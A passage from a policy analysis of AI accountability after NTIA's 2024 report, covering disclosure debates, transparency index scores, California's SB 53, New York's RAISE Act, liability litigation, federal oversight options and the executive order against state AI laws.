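Some commenters warned that disclosure could cause harm. ICLE argued that describing data sources could expose know-how and other trade secrets. DLA Piper thought disclosing information about a system's logic and data might help people contest decisions, but could also infringe privacy and intellectual property rights and make the system easier to manipulate. Mastercard gave the example of fraud detection, where transparency could help criminals get around protections.

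An insurance trade association shared BSA's worry about making companies publish their self-assessments. Goodman conceded that outside pressure may well work against rigorous self-examination.

NTIA wrote in *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* (2024) that disclosures should suit their audience and the level of risk. A developer might tell the government confidentially about a large training run, give technical details to experts, and offer the public a short label in plain language.

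This is a good answer to Mastercard, which could explain its fraud controls to a regulator without publishing them. It answers BSA's objection less well, because a company may be as wary of a regulator reading its self-assessment as of a journalist reading it. Also, if most of the detail is confidential, buyers and researchers can compare only the small part that is public.

### How much developers disclose

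In 2023, the year before NTIA's report came out, leading developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic measure of what developers publish. It scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labor.

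*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that ten developers averaged 37 points in October 2023 and fourteen averaged 58 six months later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 40 for thirteen companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

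The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline by an unknown amount. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. It also covered a different set of companies and collected information differently. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, the developers submitted their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 only seven did, and the researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is too large to dismiss easily, although it also reflects the new indicators.

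The spread of scores in 2025 is better evidence, because the researchers applied the same indicators to every company. An 81-point gap between IBM and xAI means developers still had no common practice more than a year after NTIA asked for one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. For transparency about the data, labor and computing power used to build a model, they averaged about five times as many points as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may be better placed than consumers to demand answers, which would fit Goodman's view that disclosure depends partly on market pressure.

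The index gives credit for disclosing information, whatever the information reveals. A high score therefore does not mean that a model is safe or that anyone has confirmed the company's disclosures.

### Disclosure becomes law

The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, so the index does not capture the effect of California's SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers of frontier models (the most advanced foundation models) must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report includes the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any third parties. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on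 Catastrophic Risk* (2025), all of this can go into a system card or model card.

SB 53 thus turns some of the voluntary documents NTIA praised into legal requirements. Its resemblance to recommendation 2 is not evidence that NTIA influenced the law, whose sponsors included the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Secure AI Project. The law is much narrower than what NTIA wanted. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so developers don't have to disclose whether a hiring tool discriminates. According to a committee of the California Assembly (2025), the bill also sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers explain in their own way whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so two reports that comply can still be as hard to compare as the cards for GPT-4 and BLOOMZ.

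SB 53 also created an incident reporting system for developers and the public. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which departs from NTIA's advice to record near misses.

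The public will see little of what the state collects. From 2027 the office will publish anonymized totals once a year, according to McGuireWoods (2025), and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers give the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California has in effect adopted the layered disclosure that NTIA recommended.

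New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments bringing it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the two states now require identical transparency reports. These shared requirements are the closest the United States has to a common standard, though they cover only frontier models. The states' rules on reporting incidents still differ, and New York requires developers to report them within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

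A New York incident report must state the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules. If its rules standardize the descriptions, New York's records could be easier to compare with one another than California's. Federal legislation overriding state AI laws could prevent this.

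The European Union goes further on training data. NTIA cited a 2023 proposal by the European Parliament that providers of foundation models publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. The AI Act as adopted requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of all their training content. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Training data is one of the subjects on which Wan and colleagues found developers most opaque.

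Checking what companies publish remains the hardest part of disclosure. SB 53 makes large developers describe any outside evaluation but does not require them to have one. It penalizes false or misleading statements unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and lawmakers cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The attorney general would first have to learn that a statement was false, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who come forward, but lawmakers removed that protection for contractors, who may include some of the people who test models.

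## Liability, regulators and government purchasing

NTIA committed itself to very little on consequences, the last link in its accountability chain. Recommendation 3 calls only for further recommendations on how existing liability rules apply to AI. NTIA proposed no liability rule, and wrote in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that how AI liability should work was "largely beyond the scope" of its report. It expected courts, agencies and legislatures to work that out over time.

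### What existing law could do

NTIA thought AI was already subject to some regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department's civil rights division and two other agencies had jointly declared that their existing powers covered automated systems. The FTC had pursued the sellers of an app that supposedly detected melanoma from phone pictures, and had made some companies destroy algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that lenders must explain why they refuse credit, even when they use an algorithm to decide.

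CDT, a digital rights group, told NTIA that the companies building and using AI do not always resemble the entities that civil rights and consumer laws have traditionally covered. In the hiring example, the retailer is plainly an employer, but the vendor can say that it only sells software.

A federal court in California has since considered that defense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software, which employers use to screen candidates, discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The claims rest on statutes decades older than NTIA's report, and the rulings suggest that existing law may apply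 to vendors more readily than CDT feared.

### The questions NTIA left open

NTIA listed the points on which it thought the law needed to be clearer. The main ones were:

- Who should be responsible for harm from an AI system, and how should developers, deployers and others share that responsibility?
- Should they pay only when they were at fault, or should liability be strict, meaning that they pay for the harm however careful they were?
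- Should auditors answer for faulty audits, and only to their clients or also to the public?
- Are existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection, labor and contracts sufficient?

Anthropic warned that making model developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, urged resistance to any effort to exempt those who develop, deploy and use AI from liability for the harm they cause. These positions are compatible, because developers can be liable for some harms without being solely responsible for all of them. The harder disagreement is over how to divide liability. Salesforce, a business software company, argued that developers like itself often make general, low-risk tools, and that only the customer knows how it is using them and whom it has told. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted joint responsibility, on the principle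 that the polluter pays.

Several commenters wanted to place responsibility on whoever was best able to prevent the harm. In the hiring example, most of the blame should fall on the vendor if it withheld information about its data, and on the retailer if it ignored a clear warning. The rule is sensible, but a court can apply it only if someone kept a record of what the vendor disclosed.

The choice between fault and strict liability determines what the rejected applicant has to prove. Under a fault rule, she must show that the vendor or retailer was careless, for example by skipping a test that a reasonable company would have run. Under a strict rule, she need only show that the tool harmed her, which is easier but leaves a careful company without a defense. Durbin raised a related problem with laws that require proof of intent. Software has no intentions, so a company might escape such a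 law by automating a decision that a manager used to make.

Minnesota has tried strict liability in one narrow area. Its law HF 1606, in force since August 2026, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or software from letting users create sexualized versions of images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law under the First Amendment. It complains that liability depends only on whether a user made a forbidden image (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The company says it already bans this conduct, which might help it under a fault rule but not under this one.

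Making auditors liable would give them a reason to be strict with the clients who pay them. An applicant rejected by an audited system has no contract with the auditor, so an auditor answerable only to its client would owe her nothing for a careless report. But liability would also make audits more expensive, and could drive auditors away from the newest systems, where they are most likely to miss something. The Future Society, a nonprofit, told NTIA that auditors should not bear all the liability because they can't be relied on to detect novel risks. It preferred to share liability among developers, deployers and auditors, and warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit mainly to avoid responsibility.

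### Proving a case

An injured person often has too little information to sue. CDT pointed out that a plaintiff may be unable to establish even a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that the other side must respond. She may not know that an AI system was involved, let alone how it was trained or what happened to similar applicants.

Disclosures and audits can supply the missing evidence. The audit's 70% selection ratio is evidence that the tool disadvantages women as a group, and a datasheet listing only office workers suggests why. The retailer's logs could show whether a recruiter looked at the rejected applicant's file. Twenty-three state and territory attorneys general told NTIA that if companies must disclose key elements of high-risk systems, "individuals can be empowered to decide what systems are fair". Their support matters because they enforce consumer protection law and could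 use the disclosures themselves.

Such evidence has limits, because the 70% ratio describes a group and does not prove that this applicant would have got the job if the tool had been fair. Records can also help the defense, since a vendor can use them to show the court that it tested carefully and fixed the problems it found. NTIA counted this as a benefit, and it gives careful companies one reason to want documentation rules. A company that expects bad results has reason to oppose them, because every test it runs may become evidence against it.

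### Safe harbors and voluntary labels

A safe harbor, a rule that shields those who meet stated conditions from liability, could reduce that fear. Commenters proposed safe harbors both for researchers who examine AI systems and for companies that make or use them.

Researchers who test a company's system without permission risk being sued or losing access. Mozilla's audit project wanted auditors who publish unfavorable results to be protected from retaliation. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago also asked for legal protection for people who study algorithms. This kind of safe harbor takes little or nothing from people harmed by AI, who may well benefit from the research.

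For companies, the startup group Engine pointed approvingly to an FTC children's privacy program that lets them satisfy the law by following approved industry guidelines. The objection is that protecting a company from liability takes a legal claim away from the person it injured. If passing an easy audit protected the hiring vendor from lawsuits, the applicant would be worse off than with no audit. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, considered liability waivers inappropriate, and Durbin's warning applies here too.

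NTIA took no side, and noted that only a small minority of commenters had discussed safe harbors. It mentioned a narrower possibility, a safe harbor for companies that share safety information with one another. Such a rule could protect the vendor's report of its withdrawn update without protecting the vendor if the update had rejected anyone. That would be the best place to start, because it encourages reporting while taking little protection away from injured people. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy had combined safe harbors for software companies with new liability rules, which is important because a safe harbor does little for a company that faces no liability.

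Another idea was voluntary certification modeled on Energy Star, the federal label for efficient appliances. A manufacturer can have its refrigerator certified against published criteria, and buyers who see the label expect lower electricity bills. The prospect of sales gives manufacturers a reason to meet the criteria, so nobody has to sue. But electricity use is easy to measure, and the person who chooses the refrigerator usually pays for the power. With the hiring tool, the retailer makes the choice and applicants suffer if it is a bad one. A label would therefore help most where retailers already worry about lawsuits or their reputation.

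Even voluntary promises can have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

### Liability law since the report

NTIA noted that a European directive on AI liability, proposed in 2022, could have effects outside Europe. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. This addressed much the same problem that CDT raised in its comment. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Europe's revised product liability directive covers software, but it deals with injury, damaged property and lost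 data, so it would not help a job applicant who suffered discrimination.

In September 2025 Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The bill would supply one of the supplementary rules that NTIA contemplated in recommendation 3. But Durbin had already pressed for liability in his comment to NTIA, so the bill is poor evidence that the report influenced him.

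Courts have begun to consider the same idea without waiting for Congress. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Like the Workday rulings, this one let the case proceed without deciding whether the company was liable.

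### Designing federal oversight

Commenters who wanted government oversight disagreed about who should provide it. One option was to leave AI to existing regulators. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already understands hiring discrimination, and a medical regulator understands medical devices. The drawback is that a foundation model may be used in hiring, medicine and banking at once, and each regulator would have to find its own experts to examine it.

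The central hub that Google DeepMind favored would address this by advising regulators, who would keep the power to enforce the law. In the hiring case, the hub could lend the employment commission someone who knows how to test the tool, but it could not fine the vendor.

The third option is a new agency with its own powers, which could set baseline rules for systems that no existing regulator covers. Congress would have to create it and define its jurisdiction. ICLE, the law and economics center, complained that NTIA's request had defined AI so broadly and ambiguously that it was hard to discuss regulating it. ICLE opposed an overarching framework and preferred to examine how AI interacts with each part of existing law. Defining AI is a serious problem for a new agency, whose authority would depend on the definition, but less so for an employment regulator, which can act against discrimination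 whether or not the employer's software counts as AI.

In recommendation 7, Goodman asked for central capacity but did not say whether it should be "located in existing agencies or new bodies". The tasks she described fit a hub best. Besides keeping registries, the central staff would develop common baseline requirements, support other agencies' work and represent their needs when others write audit standards. They might also oversee certification and disclosure as needed. She did not propose giving them power to punish companies. This was a reasonable compromise for an agency that could not reorganize the government, but it left open who would deal with harms that no existing regulator covered.

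The closest thing to a hub in late 2026 is the former AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, to ask how the center's mission has changed and whether it has lost staff, capacity and independence. The center's testing of the most advanced models would do little to help a regulator investigating the retailer's hiring tool.

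Outsiders also have trouble learning what the government does with these models. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog sued the administration in September 2026 for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime". NTIA wanted government capacity to give the public more reason for trust, and secrecy works against this even if the testing is good.

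### Buying AI

Recommendation 8 would use the government's spending to change company behavior. Suppose the hiring vendor wants to sell to a federal agency that requires testing and documentation. Once the vendor has done that work, it has little reason to sell the retailer an untested version. Goodman expected contract requirements to spread good practice through the economy in this way. The effect should be strongest for products that both governments and private companies buy, and absent for vendors that never seek federal business.

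The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI, on 28 March 2024, the day after NTIA's report. Biden's 2023 executive order had required the memorandum, so NTIA's recommendation was not the cause. The memorandum told agencies to assess, test and monitor AI systems that affect people's rights or safety, and generally to stop using those that did not meet its minimum practices. A second memorandum that autumn, M-24-18, covered purchasing.

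The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025. Its memorandum on use, M-25-21, encourages faster adoption but still requires testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. Its memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and restricts vendors' use of government data for training. This part of federal policy therefore still resembles recommendation 8 after the change of president, presumably in part because any government, as a customer, wants products that work.

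### The campaign against state AI laws

In 2023 the trade group USTelecom told NTIA that the federal government should address the "emerging problem of inconsistent state laws". Trump sought to address it in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Federal Register, 2025). The order instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones.

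The list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information. NTIA had wanted more disclosure in 2024, but its parent, the Commerce Department, now had to look for disclosure laws to oppose. The order still left room for disclosure. It told the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering, within 90 days of the list's publication, a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could give buyers the comparable documents that recommendation 2 sought, but if it were weak, it would remove disclosures that states already require.

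The order gave NTIA itself a part in penalizing states. Its head had to issue a notice setting conditions for unspent money in the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42 billion fund for internet access. States with onerous AI laws would lose their share of the "non-deployment" money, which pays for things other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Experts quickly pointed to possible legal problems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). NTIA's role conflicts with recommendation 6, since if a state required audits of high-risk systems, its law might be put on the list.

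The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The Commerce list, the broadband conditions and a required FTC statement were due on 11 March, but none had appeared by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). As of June, the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state over an AI law or withhold money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). State lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. One bill, awaiting the Illinois governor's signature, would require developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies.

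In a policy statement proposed on 1 July, the FTC said it would treat it as unfair or deceptive for a company to distort an AI system's outputs toward undisclosed aims, such as an ideological agenda (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). Executive Order 14365 had called for the FTC to explain when this principle overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order's leading example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since revised.

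The hiring tool shows a problem with that argument, because its scores are predictions that may be wrong about shop staff. If the vendor corrects the tool and the selection ratio rises from 70% to 90%, the new scores may be more accurate. The order's concern makes more sense if a law pushed the vendor to change accurate scores just to reach a target. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected more broadly that complying with a state consumer law is not deceptive and that the FTC lacks the authority to override such laws.

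In August the Justice Department entered xAI's case against Minnesota. Constantin reports that the department did not take a side on whether the judge should block the state's law. It argued that the law goes further than federal law, and that heavy state regulation could slow the industry.

NTIA moved more slowly. Its administrator, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June that guidance on the remaining broadband money would come "this summer", as Roll Call reported in *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 3 September NTIA announced that part of the roughly $21 billion left would pay for connections to places that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses for later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The order's penalty applies to those other uses, so spending on new connections reduces the amount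 NTIA can withhold over AI laws.

On 30 September six senators, two of them Republicans, were still pressing NTIA for the missing guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). By 12 November states had received lists of eligible locations for NTIA's new construction round (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026). State broadband offices then had about three months to deal with challenges to the lists.
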